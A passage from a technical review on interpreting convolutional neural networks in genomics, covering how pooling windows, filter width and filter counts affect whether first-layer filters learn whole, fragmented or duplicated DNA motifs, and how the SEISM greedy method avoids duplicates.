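| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.954 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 25 | 5 | 0.958 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.968 | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 0.648 | 0% |

Pooling windows normally sit side by side, but they can overlap. Koo and Eddy compared an ordinary first window of two positions with a window of 50 that moved only two positions at a time, so both produced the same number of pooled scores. Both networks had a second pooling window of 50 and the same number of weights, and differed only in the width of the first window. The match rate was 0.7% with the first window of two and 89.3% with the first window of 50. This rules out the second window and the number of pooled scores as explanations.

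Overlapping windows preserve some information about position, because a high score first appears in the pooled output when the moving window reaches it. A deeper layer could in principle use where two scores first appear to calculate the distance between them. The high match rate suggests that training rarely produced this solution. The network also predicted noticeably worse than the other networks with 19-letter filters, so using wide overlapping windows to get whole motifs can make predictions worse.

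Small pooling windows do not always lead to fragments. When Koo and Eddy kept the window of two but narrowed the second-layer filters from five positions to one, 74.7% of the first-layer filters matched a planted motif. (Their text gives 87%, but their table shows that this is the share matching any JASPAR motif.) A second-layer filter of width 1 receives the scores of all 30 first-layer filters at only one pooled position. The network still had precise information about position, but its second layer could no longer use it to join fragments that scored highest at different pooled positions.

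This change does not prevent every kind of split. In the earlier example, the filters that held the two halves of TTGCATCC scored highest at the same position, so a second-layer filter of width 1 can still add their scores. Such pairs need fragments in compatible columns, which random starting weights will only sometimes provide. These pairs may partly explain why a quarter of the filters still had no match.

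Filter width mattered much less than pooling. When the pooling window was 4, filters nine letters wide almost never matched a planted motif, but 98.0% did when it was 25. The motifs of MEF2A, SRF, STAT1 and CEBPB are too long for a nine-letter filter, so filters that matched them held only part of the motif, although Koo and Eddy could recognise it in the logo. A significant Tomtom match therefore means that a filter resembles a motif, but the filter may not hold all of it.

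Three-letter filters in the first layer were enough for accurate prediction when the pooling window was two. Each second-layer filter then covered 12 letters of DNA and could combine the three-letter pieces in order. That network reached an AUROC of 0.968, about as high as the networks with 19-letter filters. With a window of 50, the second layer could no longer put the pieces in order, and the AUROC fell to 0.648. So a bottleneck produces whole motifs only if the filters before it are long enough to hold them, and with shorter filters the network predicts badly.

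### Whole motifs form just before the bottleneck

If the networks with small windows predicted so well from fragments, their later layers should have contained the whole motifs. This is usually hard to check, because pooling obscures which letters produced a high score in the second layer. In the network without pooling after its first layer, each second-layer filter covers an exact stretch of 23 letters, so Koo and Eddy could cut out the highest-scoring stretches and draw logos as they did for the first layer.

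The network assembled the planted motifs in its second layer, where 84.7% of the 128 filters matched one, compared with 0.7% of first-layer filters. About 108 second-layer filters therefore matched motifs for only 12 proteins, so many were duplicates.

Koo and Eddy then added a third convolutional layer and put the first pooling step after it. No first-layer filters and only 0.6% of second-layer filters matched a planted motif, but 89.1% of third-layer filters did. Whole motifs had again formed in the layer just before the large pooling window. A researcher who examined only the first layer would have found none of the planted motifs, although the network had learned them.

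### More filters mean more duplicates

The large pooling window removed most fragments, but it didn't limit each motif to a single filter. Koo and Eddy found that several filters often learned slightly different versions of the same motif. With real DNA, a researcher might mistake these for differences in what a protein binds. In this experiment, each protein had only one motif, planted in two orientations, so differences between filters of the same orientation came from training.

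The two orientations complicate the count of duplicates. A filter that detects a motif on one strand will usually miss it on the other, so a network may need separate filters for TTGC and GCAA. The 12 proteins can therefore account for somewhat fewer than 24 useful filters, because some motifs read the same on both strands.

| First-layer filters | AUROC | Matching a planted motif | Approximate number matching |
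|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.973 | 98.0% | 29 |
| 60 | 0.972 | 96.0% | 58 |
| 90 | 0.968 | 90.9% | 82 |
| 120 | 0.963 | 88.7% | 106 |

All these networks had a first pooling window of 25. Even allowing a separate filter for each motif orientation, about five of the 29 matching filters in the smallest network were duplicates, as were about 82 of the 106 in the largest. The duplicates did not improve prediction on this simple task, but nothing in training discouraged them, because a wide pooling window discourages only fragments.

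### Does the same happen in real DNA?

Koo and Eddy repeated the comparison on human DNA, using ChIP-seq data for the same 12 proteins. ChIP-seq maps where a protein binds to the genome. The data came from the public DeepSEA collection and contained 270,382 training sequences and 23,768 test sequences of 1,000 letters each. Nobody knows all the patterns that matter in these sequences, so Koo and Eddy counted how many filters matched the JASPAR motifs of the 12 proteins.

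They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when positive examples are rare.

| First pooling window | Filters matching a motif of the 12 proteins | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 2.0% | 0.918 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.911 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 50.7% | 0.907 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.903 | 0.583 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 0.903 | 0.580 |
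| 50 | 73.3% | 0.903 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 74.0% | 0.889 | 0.554 |

Larger windows again gave more recognisable motifs. In the network without pooling, 2.0% of first-layer filters and 62.5% of second-layer filters matched a motif of one of the 12 proteins. The second layer was therefore assembling motifs here too.

The quarter of filters without a match at large windows may not all have failed. Real DNA contains binding sites for many other proteins, and a filter that has learned one of those motifs may help the prediction without counting as a match. With a window of 25, 93.3% of filters matched something in JASPAR, though such matches can be misleading.

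With a window of 4, half the filters matched motifs in the real dataset, but only 12.7% did in synthetic DNA. No single window size therefore separates fragments from whole motifs in every dataset. The real dataset had about 15 times as many training sequences, which may have let more filters learn whole motifs, but Koo and Eddy did not test this.

This time, networks with readable filters performed slightly worse. Going from no pooling to a window of 25 lowered the AUROC by 0.015 and the AUPR by 0.046. Koo and Eddy's explanation is that a network can combine fragments into many patterns, whereas one with whole-motif filters can detect only about as many patterns as it has filters. Thirty filters were enough for 12 planted motifs but probably too few for real DNA.

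The effect of adding filters supports this explanation. With a window of 25, going from 30 to 120 filters raised the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.920 and the AUPR from 0.580 to 0.637. Both values were slightly higher than for the network without pooling, but that network had only 30 filters. Koo and Eddy don't report a comparison in which both designs had 120.

However, the match rates they give for these larger networks are unreliable. For 60, 90 and 120 filters, the table for real DNA lists 96.0%, 90.9% and 88.7%, the same as for synthetic DNA. The standard deviations and the rates for JASPAR as a whole are also identical. In every other design with a large pooling window, the match rate on real DNA was at least 14 percentage points lower than on synthetic DNA, so six identical pairs of results are almost certainly a copying error. Koo and Eddy use these figures to argue that more filters raised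 the share of relevant matches on real DNA, so that claim has no reliable numerical support. They also report that the network with 120 filters found the motifs of Arid3, SP1 and STAT1, which the network with 30 had struggled to detect. This may well be correct, but they give no counts for it.

Filter width may matter more in real DNA than in the synthetic test. With a window of 4, narrowing the filters from 19 letters to nine reduced Koo and Eddy's match rate from 50.7% to 18.7%. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues also found more matches per network with wider filters in their 1,000 networks for pancreatic tissue. But wider filters were also more likely to have a constant output, which is useless for prediction. These networks also differed in the number of filters, so the effect of width alone is uncertain.

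### Networks with attention

In many newer genomic networks, the convolutional layers feed into layers that relate distant parts of a sequence. An attention layer lets each position draw on information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the input, and a transformer stacks several attention layers together with fully connected ones. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer processes the positions in order and carries a running summary forward. Researchers hope to infer interactions between motifs from the attention layer's weights, but this works only if the filters that feed it have learned recognisable motifs.

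Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, tested whether the effect of pooling holds in hybrid networks. Using Koo and Eddy's synthetic task, they compared three sets of initial layers: one convolutional layer with a pooling window of 24, two convolutional layers with pooling windows of 4 and 6, and a version of the two-layer design with an LSTM in place of the second convolutional layer. All three produced outputs of the same length. They then added various combinations of LSTM, attention and transformer layers, for 17 designs in all.

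With the usual ReLU activation, designs with an initial pooling window of 24 learned the planted motifs well, whatever layers followed. Those with an initial window of 4 matched far fewer, although changing the first layer's activation function largely solved this. These early design choices affected the network's readability more than the attention layers did. Ghotra and colleagues conclude that after a small pooling window, the LSTM and attention layers help to assemble motifs from fragments. An attention map from such a network could therefore show two halves of one motif being joined, which a researcher might mistake for an interaction between two proteins.

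They trained each design ten times but reported only the three runs with the best predictions, because some of the deepest transformers failed to train. The results therefore come from successful networks, and a typical run might look different.

Researchers have since used pooling size to influence how networks learn motifs. For example, *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* tests its method on a shallow network with a first pooling window of 50, designed to learn whole motifs, and a deeper network with small pooling windows, designed to learn distributed representations of them.

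### Repeats, and a case where a large window fails

Lee and Koo (2021), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs via information maximization*, repeated the synthetic test with 11 of the 12 proteins and 128 filters. With a first window of 4, an average of 26.3% of filters over ten runs matched a planted motif. With a window of 25, nearly all did, and the network found every motif. They also report that filters that learn motifs well are often highly redundant. They consider this redundancy unavoidable with current ways of setting the starting weights, because good predictions require many filters.

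Koo worked on both of these follow-up studies. *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method* (Zeng, Park and Nakai, 2021), from an independent group, used the same seven pairs of pooling windows to distinguish promoters, where gene transcription begins, from enhancers, which increase transcription from a distance. On two datasets, the AUROC stayed between about 0.90 and 0.92 for all seven pairs. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 90 raised the AUROC to about 0.93, and 120 filters gave little or no further gain.

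This confirms that the pooling window has little effect on prediction. Zeng and colleagues suggest that surplus filters learn no motifs and that filter width has little effect on motif learning, but they never compared their filters with known motifs. Prediction quality can't support either conclusion, since Koo and Eddy's networks predicted equally well with and without recognisable filters. The task may not have required whole motifs, because promoters contained much more G and C than enhancers (61% against 45% in the larger dataset) and the network relied partly on this difference.

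The training data can also change what filters learn. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoAug*, trained a network modelled on Basset, with 300 filters and a first pooling window of three. In some runs they randomly altered the training sequences, such as by mutating letters or by inserting and deleting short stretches, then finished training on the original DNA. Random mutations and combinations of alterations clearly increased the share of first-layer filters that matched JASPAR motifs, without any change to the network's design. The true motifs in these data are unknown, so some of the additional matches may be irrelevant to the prediction.

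Even with a large pooling window, filters may not learn whole motifs that the prediction doesn't need. Lee and Koo planted the SRF motif in every positive sequence, along with one to three sites drawn from five other motifs. The negative sequences were shuffled versions of the positive ones, so SRF alone was enough to tell the two groups apart. Once the network could recognise SRF, it had little error left from which to learn the other five. With a first pooling window of 25 and 64 filters, only 38.3% of filters matched any of the six planted motifs, compared with nearly all filters with the same pooling window when the network had to predict each protein separately.

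## What goes wrong when filters are read one by one?

Researchers often take a match between a filter's logo and a protein's motif in a database as evidence that the network uses that motif, and they take several filters for one motif as a sign that the motif is important. Fragments and duplicates can make both conclusions wrong, even when the network predicts well.

### A match in the database

Koo and Eddy could check how reliable a database match is because they compared every filter with both the whole JASPAR database and the motifs they had planted.

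| First-layer filter width | First pooling window | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 (no pooling) | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 19 | 4 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 19 | 25 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 23.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 16.0% | 0% |

In the network without pooling, 36 of the 150 filters from five runs matched a known motif, but only one matched a planted motif. With a pooling window of 25, 148 filters matched a known motif, and 147 of them matched a planted one. A researcher working with real DNA sees only the matches to known motifs and has no list of planted motifs to check them against, so the 35 wrong matches from the network without pooling would have looked like discoveries.

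A filter's match to a known motif can be misleading, as the three-letter filters show most clearly. They are far too short to hold a typical binding motif, yet nearly a quarter of them matched one when the pooling window was 2. With a window of 50, the network predicted badly, but 16% of its filters still matched a motif.

Part of this is due to chance. With an E-value cut-off of 0.1, at most about one filter in ten should match by chance, but the rate here was more than twice that. Koo and Eddy do not explain the excess. One likely reason is that a fragment of a planted motif also resembles parts of other motifs, since many proteins bind sites that share a few letters.

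A filter that matches no known motif is also hard to interpret. Pei, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, trained two networks with Basset's design on thousands of human datasets. They matched 108 of 300 filters in one network and 113 of 300 in the other to known motifs, and suggested that the unmatched filters pointed to motifs missing from the database. But they also saw many filters that covered only part of a known motif, as expected with a pooling window of three, so some of the apparently new motifs may be parts of known ones.

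### Counting the filters for a motif

Equally important motifs can end up with different numbers of filters, as in Koo and Eddy's synthetic data. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, using the two-part motif of the protein REST. In one simulated dataset, every positive sequence contained both halves of the motif, while a quarter of the negative sequences contained only the left half and another quarter only the right. The two halves were therefore equally important. In ExplaiNN, which gives each filter its own small network, one filter matched the left half and three matched the right.

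The number of filters that learn a motif is sometimes related to its importance. In another dataset, one version of the motif for the protein JUND appeared in 75% of the positive sequences and a second version in 25%. A standard convolutional network learned the first version three times and the second once. A common motif contributes to more of the training updates, so more filters may move towards it. But these are small counts from single networks, and with real DNA a researcher can't tell whether extra filters result from a motif's importance or from the random starting weights.

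The absence of a filter for a motif also doesn't show that the motif is unimportant. Tseng and colleagues trained a standard network with 20 first-layer filters to predict accessible DNA in a liver cell line. At least seven filters matched the CTCF motif and three matched motifs of the FOX family. None matched the HNF, TEAD, CEBP or FOS–JUN motifs, although other research supports a role for all four in these cells. ARGMINN, which the team designed to keep filters distinct, had at least one filter for each of the four. Both networks were 73.0% accurate. The standard network may have assembled the missing motifs in its deeper layers or relied on other signals, but someone who counted its filters would have concluded that CTCF mattered most and that these four motifs didn't matter. Some of the CTCF filters must also have been incomplete, because they were 15 letters wide and the CTCF site has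 19.

A much larger count of repeated filters comes from education research. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) trained a network to detect students who "game" a mathematics program, for example by guessing or extracting answers from its hints. Each of the network's 2,048 filters described three consecutive student actions. A penalty pushed every weight towards 0 or 1, so two filters could become exact copies, which almost never happens with ordinary weights.

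Pinto and Paquette divided training into 50 periods, which they called eras, and saved all the filters at the end of each one, for a total of 102,400. Of these, 25,981 had a precision above 0.3, meaning more than 30% of the action sequences they matched were real cases of gaming. Only 1,359 of those filters, or 5.2%, were unique.

The training procedure produced much of this repetition, although Pinto and Paquette suggest that the network kept learning the same filters. At the end of each era, they reset only the filters that were empty or had a precision below 0.3. The others carried over into the next era, and any that did not change were saved again. If 1,359 different filters each survived for an average of about 19 eras, they would produce all 25,981 saved filters without a single duplicate within any era. The 5.2% therefore reflects repeats across restarts and does not measure how often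 joint training duplicates a filter within one run.

Pinto and Paquette then removed each filter if a more general one already covered its matches, which left 210 of the 1,359. This redundancy goes beyond exact copies, but it may also come partly from the restarts, because a later era could refine a filter left over from an earlier one.

### Removing one filter at a time

A more direct way to measure a filter's importance is to block it and see how the predictions change. Kelley and colleagues did this with filter nullification. They replaced a filter's output at every position with its average output over the test set, so the filter no longer carried any information about the sequence. If $d_{i,c}$ is the resulting change in predicted accessibility in cell type *c*, the influence of filter *i* is

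$$I_i=\sum_{c} d_{i,c}^{\,2}$$

This works well if each motif has one filter, but copies can hide a motif's importance. Suppose a network converts its final score into a probability with the logistic function, and a motif raises that score from −3 to 4. The predicted probability of binding rises from 4.7% to 98.2%. Suppose also that the motif is rare, so a filter's average output is close to zero and nullifying it is almost the same as deleting it.

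If a single filter holds the motif, nullifying it lowers the prediction by 93.5 percentage points. If seven equal copies each add 1 to the score instead, nullifying one leaves a score of 3 and a probability of 95.3%, a drop of only 2.9 points. The other six copies keep the probability close to its maximum each time, so the seven separate drops add up to 21 points, less than a quarter of the motif's real effect. When the changes are squared, each copy's influence is only about a thousandth of the single filter's.

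Seven copies is a realistic number. *ExplaiNN* reports a nullification test on a version of DanQ trained to predict where 50 proteins bind. Seven of its filters matched motifs of the FOX family. Nullifying them one at a time gave results consistent with the importance scores from the ExplaiNN network, in which one FOX filter contributed more than any other to predictions for the protein FOXA1. This suggests that nullification can indicate which proteins a filter helps to predict. But because the test blocked only one filter at a time, it does not measure how much DanQ relied on the FOX motif as a whole, or how far the single-filter results understated that reliance.

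Blocking all seven filters together would give a better estimate, but a researcher must first decide which filters belong to the same motif. This is difficult when some hold fragments that Tomtom does not match to a known motif.

Thresholds can make the problem worse. *Discovery of widespread transcription initiation at microsatellites* describes networks that predict how much transcription begins at short repeated stretches of DNA. The researchers removed each of the 50 first-layer filters in turn and measured the accuracy with the remaining 49. They also retrained each network ten times, and counted a filter as influential only if removing it had a larger effect than retraining alone. The threshold helps exclude noise, but it could also exclude every copy of an essential motif if removing any one copy had little effect.

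Nullification can also exaggerate a filter's importance. If two nearly identical filters have large output weights that nearly cancel, nullifying one may change the prediction greatly even though the pair contributed little.

### A clear logo with no effect

A logo shows which sequences a filter responds to, but not how later layers use the response. A filter can keep a recognisable pattern of weights and still contribute nothing to the prediction, as the losing neurons did in Wang's experiments.

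The ExplaiNN network makes such cases easier to find because its prediction is a weighted sum with one term for each filter's small network. In a version with 100 filters, several filters could match the same protein's motif, and some of them did not contribute to the predictions. Some CTCF-like filters even had negative weights for CTCF, but these weights had no biological meaning and were not evidence that a CTCF site makes CTCF binding less likely. When *ExplaiNN* multiplied them by the small networks' outputs for real sequences, the products were negligible, so the network was not using those filters to predict CTCF binding.

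In most networks, a filter's output passes through several more layers before it reaches a prediction, so no single weight connects the two. These networks also often use the same filters to make predictions for many proteins or cell types. As Koo and Eddy point out, a filter's logo does not show which predictions the filter contributes to, or how the network combines it with other filters.

A filter with no recognisable motif can still have a large effect. When Pei and colleagues nullified the first-layer filters of their two networks, they found that many filters without a Tomtom match had a high influence. Keeping only the matched filters would have discarded some of the most influential ones.

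### Filters that respond to the wrong sequences

A network that relies on fragments needs its later layers to reject the many that occur in DNA by chance without forming a motif.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether they could defeat this check. They trained a standard network to detect the motif of the protein SPI1 in simulated 500-letter sequences, and it reached 88% accuracy. For each first-layer filter, they found the short sequence that produced the highest score. They joined these pieces in random order to make new 500-letter sequences and checked that none contained the SPI1 motif on either strand. The network's accuracy fell to 55% on these sequences, which means it wrongly predicted binding for 45% of them.

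A second test produced the opposite error. Tseng and colleagues took sequences with a real SPI1 motif and filled the space around it with the pieces that scored lowest on the filters. These pieces outweighed the motif, and accuracy fell to 48%, so the network missed the motif in slightly more than half of the sequences.

Tomtom labelled at least four of the standard network's filters as SPI1, but the matches were weak. The best had a q-value of about 0.03, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ for the SPI1 filter in ARGMINN. This fits with the success of the first test, because if a filter held the whole motif, its highest-scoring sequence would normally contain the motif too.

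These results don't show how often the network would fail on natural DNA, because Tseng and colleagues built the sequences to exploit its filters, and nothing like them appeared in training. Even so, the network correctly rejected more than half of the sequences without a motif, so its later layers were not simply adding up high scores. Its design also made fragments likely, because it had three convolutional layers before its first pooling step. In Koo and Eddy's similar network, whole motifs formed mainly in the third layer. Tseng and colleagues say the same attack does not work on ARGMINN, but they give no accuracy figure for comparison.

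Tseng and colleagues also showed how this weakness could affect the design of new DNA. They used Ledidi, a program that edits a sequence until a chosen network predicts the desired result, to produce 1,024 sequences that should bind SPI1 according to the standard network and another 1,024 according to ARGMINN. The sequences designed with the standard network contained significantly weaker versions of the true motif. That network could give a high prediction without a strong SPI1 site, so a laboratory that made those sequences might find that SPI1 bound them poorly.

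### Filters as a source of hypotheses

Researchers do not always need a complete account of how a network works. Koo and Eddy argue that motifs found in filters can still suggest hypotheses for experiments. If a filter resembles a known motif, a laboratory can alter that motif in the DNA and test whether the protein still binds. The result does not depend on whether the filter was a duplicate or held only part of the motif.

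Pei and colleagues offer some support for this. One of their filters matched the motif of HNF4G, a protein that helps control genes. The filter influenced predicted accessibility most in tissues such as the colon, stomach and pancreas, and its influence across tissues had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the HNF4G gene. Across all the matched filters in that network, such correlations were significantly higher for strong Tomtom matches than for weak ones, so a strong match is a better reason to do an experiment.

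This approach becomes less useful as more of its suggestions are wrong. In Koo and Eddy's network with a pooling window of 25, nearly every match would have led a laboratory to a planted motif. In the network without pooling, the laboratory would have had to follow up 36 matches to find one.

Researchers still use first-layer filters in this way. In *WTKO-CNN*, Dey (2026) trained a network to tell whether a stretch of accessible DNA came from normal mouse cells or from cells that lacked one of three proteins (RelA, LSD1 or Ebf1). The data came from ATAC-seq, which maps accessible DNA, and accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. The first layer had 64 filters, each ten letters wide, and Dey treated each one as a PWM. The first pooling window was only two positions wide, a size that usually produced fragments in Koo and Eddy's tests.

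Dey trained the network five times, collected the short sequences (k-mers) that scored highest for each filter, and kept those that recurred in several runs. She then used a motif-finding program called MEME to search the pooled k-mers for shared patterns, rather than relying on single logos. This is safer than assuming one motif per filter, because MEME can combine overlapping fragments from different filters. Keeping only recurring k-mers also helps remove accidents of a single run, though it can't remove a fragment that the network learns easily every time. Dey also used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each letter affects a prediction.

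The last step was a Tomtom search with the same loose P-value cut-off that Li used, 0.05. For the LSD1 data, Dey lists just one motif from the filters, CCSCGCGCCC, where S again means C or G. Dey lists this motif twice, once with matches to proteins such as SP1 and KLF16 and once with matches to HES1, TCF4 and ZIC1. The search could not show which of these proteins, if any, was relevant.

Dey also checked the results with HOMER, a program that searches for motifs unusually common in a set of sequences. For the Ebf1 data, the filters had produced motifs for the EBF and RUNX families. HOMER found the EBF1 motif in 21% of the regions accessible only in normal cells and 8% of those accessible only in cells without Ebf1. The RUNX1 motif showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 15% and 44% of these regions, respectively. This is good evidence that both motifs distinguish the two conditions. The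 LSD1 result has no comparable support, since the leading motifs Dey reports from HOMER, such as ACAGGAAGTG for the protein ETS1, look nothing like CCSCGCGCCC.

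## Does training filters one after another give better motifs?

Sequential training fits one filter at a time, and each new filter is trained only on the error that the earlier ones leave. Villié and colleagues used this approach in their motif-finding method, SEISM, because they thought joint training caused split and duplicated motifs. There is a clear mathematical reason why SEISM should avoid duplicates, and in tests it found known motifs about as often as the best conventional programs. There is much weaker evidence that sequential training explains this performance.

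### Training as a choice of filters

SEISM uses a network with a single layer of filters, and each filter contributes one number per sequence. For a filter with weights *w*, that number is

$$\varphi_w(x)=\max_u\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w-x_u\rVert^2}{2\omega^2}\right)$$

where $x_u$ is the one-hot table of the window at position *u*, and *ω* controls how fast the activation falls as a window departs from the filter. The maximum covers both strands of the DNA, so one filter can detect a motif in either orientation. SEISM then centres the activations by subtracting their average over all sequences.

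Let *Φ* be the table of centred activations, with a row for each of the *N* sequences and a column for each filter, and let *y* be the centred labels. The network predicts the labels by ridge regression, which chooses the output weights *a* that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\frac1N\lVert y-\Phi a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert^2$$

For any fixed set of filters *W*, there is exactly one best choice, $a=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda N I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y$. Substituting it back gives the lowest loss those filters can reach:

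$$\frac1N\Big(\lVert y\rVert^2-s(W,y)\Big),\qquad s(W,y)=y^\top\Phi\,(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda N I)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top y$$

The term $\lVert y\rVert^2$ does not depend on the filters. Training the network to its lowest loss is therefore the same as choosing the filters with the highest *s*, which Villié and colleagues call an association score. For a single filter it simplifies to

$$s(w,y)=\frac{(\varphi^\top y)^2}{\varphi^\top\varphi+\lambda N}$$

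If *λ* is negligible, the score is $\lVert y\rVert^2$ times the squared correlation between the filter's activation and the label, so it measures how much of the label's variation the filter can explain.

### Adding one filter at a time

The equivalence applies to joint training as well, where a search adjusts all the filters in *W* together to raise their combined score. SEISM searches for them greedily instead:

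1. It lists every *k*-mer in the sequences, computes each one's association score, and starts the filter at the best one.
2. It improves the filter by gradient descent, so that the filter can allow for variation in the motif.
3. It removes from the label everything that the filter's activation can explain.
4. It starts again with what remains of the label, until it has as many filters as the user asked for.

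SEISM tries several motif lengths within a range the user sets and keeps the length with the highest score. At the end, it adjusts each filter so that every column is a set of letter probabilities.

The third step is what prevents duplicates. After the first filter, with activation $\varphi_1$, the new label is

$$y'=y-\varphi_1\,\frac{\varphi_1^\top y}{\varphi_1^\top\varphi_1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\varphi_1^\top$ gives $\varphi_1^\top y'=0$. An exact copy of the first filter has the same activation, so the numerator of its association score is zero and the score does not favor selecting it. After selecting several filters, SEISM projects the label in the same way so that the projected label is uncorrelated with all their activations.

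A near-copy of the first filter also explains little of the remaining variation. If the two filters' activations have a correlation of $\rho$, the new filter can explain at most $1-\rho^2$ of that variation, or about 2% when $\rho = 0.99$. The same limit usually applies to a copy shifted by one letter, because a slight shift hardly changes the filter's best match in the whole sequence.

Subtracting the network's prediction would not work as well, because the ridge penalty shrinks the output weight and part of the label would still correlate with the first filter. Villié and colleagues note that without the projection, the search would return the same filter again.

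Statisticians call this kind of procedure forward stepwise selection, and a closely related method in signal processing is called orthogonal matching pursuit. Boosting, a family of machine-learning methods, also adds simple models one at a time to correct the remaining error.

### The eight-letter motif again

The invented motif TTGCATCC shows what the score rewards. Suppose half of a set of 200-letter sequences carry it and the other half are random, and treat each pattern as either present or absent. Every positive sequence contains the pattern. If a share *q* of the negative sequences also contain it by chance, its correlation with the label is

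$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q}}$$

| Filters | Negatives containing the pattern | Correlation with the label | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTGCATCC | 0.3% | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| TTGC | 54% | 0.55 | 30% |
| TTGC and ATCC, as two filters | 54% each | 0.68 | 46% |

Greedy training therefore strongly favors the whole motif for the first filter. Once that filter has learned the motif, only 0.6% of the variation is left, so neither half is worth adding.

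As the last row shows, even if a network optimises two filters together, the two halves explain less than half of what a single whole-motif filter does. The preference for whole motifs comes from taking each filter's maximum over the entire sequence, which hides the positions of the halves, rather than from adding filters one at a time. A jointly trained network of this kind could still get stuck with fragments, but they would not give it the lowest loss.

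Duplicates are different. With two identical filters, the combined association score is

$$\frac{(\varphi^\top y)^2}{\varphi^\top\varphi+\lambda N/2}$$

The copies split the output weight between them, which halves the effective penalty. With *λ* = 0.01, adding a copy of the whole-motif filter raises the explained share, after the penalty, from 0.956 to 0.975. A copy slightly improves the result of joint training when there is nothing else to learn, but an exact copy brings no gain in the greedy procedure.

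### How well SEISM finds known motifs

Bailey (2021) introduced the motif-finding program STREME and tested it on 40 ChIP-seq datasets from a human cell line. Each dataset came with a reference motif for the same protein or a close relative. Other researchers had measured these motifs in a different kind of experiment, so methods were not judged against motifs derived from the same type of data.

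Villié and colleagues used these 40 datasets to compare SEISM with STREME, with the older program MEME, and with CKN-seq, a one-layer network that trains its filters jointly. SEISM, STREME and MEME each reported five motifs. CKN-seq had 128 filters, because jointly trained networks do poorly with only a few. A method succeeded on a dataset if at least one of its motifs matched the reference with a Tomtom P-value of 0.01 or less.

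SEISM succeeded at least as often as STREME and MEME. CKN-seq performed poorly, even though its larger number of filters should have helped it. Five unrelated random motifs would have about a 5% chance of including a match at this cut-off, and 128 would have a 72% chance.

SEISM did slightly worse than STREME and MEME at stricter cut-offs. For the protein ATF4, its best match had a P-value of 10⁻⁶, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁸ for STREME. Villié and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from how the methods represent motifs. The reference tables, STREME and MEME all use letter probabilities, but SEISM's filters use slightly different numbers for the same preferences, so a filter can have the right motif and still match the reference less closely. For example, a column with the values 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.28, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.18 in SEISM's model.

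However, the benchmark provides little evidence about fragments or duplicates. One good match was enough for success, so a method could fill its other four places with pieces or copies of the same motif without penalty. In ChIP-seq data, the motif of the protein under study is often the strongest signal, and a greedy method would then find it with its first filter, before fitting any residual.

### Testing whether a motif is real

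A greedy search always returns the number of motifs the user requests, even after it has run out of real ones. SEISM therefore tests whether each motif is significantly associated with the labels. An ordinary test would be misleading because SEISM picked the motif for its strong association with those same labels, and even random labels have some best-scoring motif.

One solution is to find the motifs in one part of the data and test them on the rest. The test compares each motif's score on the held-out labels with its scores on random labels. This approach is fast, but it leaves fewer sequences for each step.

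The alternative, selective inference, uses all the data both to choose the motifs and to test them. It generates many sets of random labels that would have led SEISM to choose the same motifs, and checks whether the real score is high compared with the scores from those labels. No random labels would reproduce exactly the same decimal weights, so Villié and colleagues divided the space of possible motifs into small cells and required only that each chosen motif fall in the same cell as the original. In simulations with just 30 sequences, this detected real motifs more often than splitting the data. But the computing time grows so quickly with the number of motifs that the method is impractical for more than a few.

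Both tests assess each motif after removing what all the other chosen motifs explain, including those found later. This can reveal a mistake that the search never corrects. For example, if SEISM had chosen the fragment TTGC first and the whole motif TTGCATCC second, TTGC would explain almost nothing once the test had removed what TTGCATCC explains.

Villié and colleagues tried the method on real data from a ChIP-seq experiment on the retinoic acid receptor, a protein that helps control how cells specialise. They took 1,000 sequences of 500 letters, chosen to include many that the receptor binds. They set the number of motifs to four and used the version of the test that splits the data.

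| Motif, in order of discovery | P-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.23 |

The first motif matched the known one for the receptor. Villié and colleagues count only this motif as significant and conclude that SEISM can infer the right number of motifs. This conclusion depends on the significance cut-off. The second motif would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but narrowly fails the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0125, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests. They mention this correction as an option but do not study how SEISM should handle multiple tests.

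The second P-value may also reflect signal left over from the first motif. In the simulations, the label depended on only one motif, but SEISM's first filter did not capture it perfectly. Under selective inference, the second filter sometimes picked up the weak remaining signal and looked more significant than it should have. A small P-value means that a filter explains something the others do not, which could be a separate motif or a correction to an imperfect one.

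### Was it the order of training?

The only direct comparison with joint training in the SEISM paper is with CKN-seq, which performed poorly. Villié and colleagues take this as evidence for greedy optimisation, but SEISM and CKN-seq also differ in several other ways.

The two methods use different models. *Biological Sequence Modeling with Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Chen, Jacob and Mairal, 2019) introduced CKN-seq. It combines a convolutional network with kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between sequences, and uses a mathematical shortcut called the Nyström approximation. Chen and colleagues report that CKN-seq's logos matched the true motifs well in simulated data, so joint training does not always prevent the model from finding them. Jacob worked on both methods.

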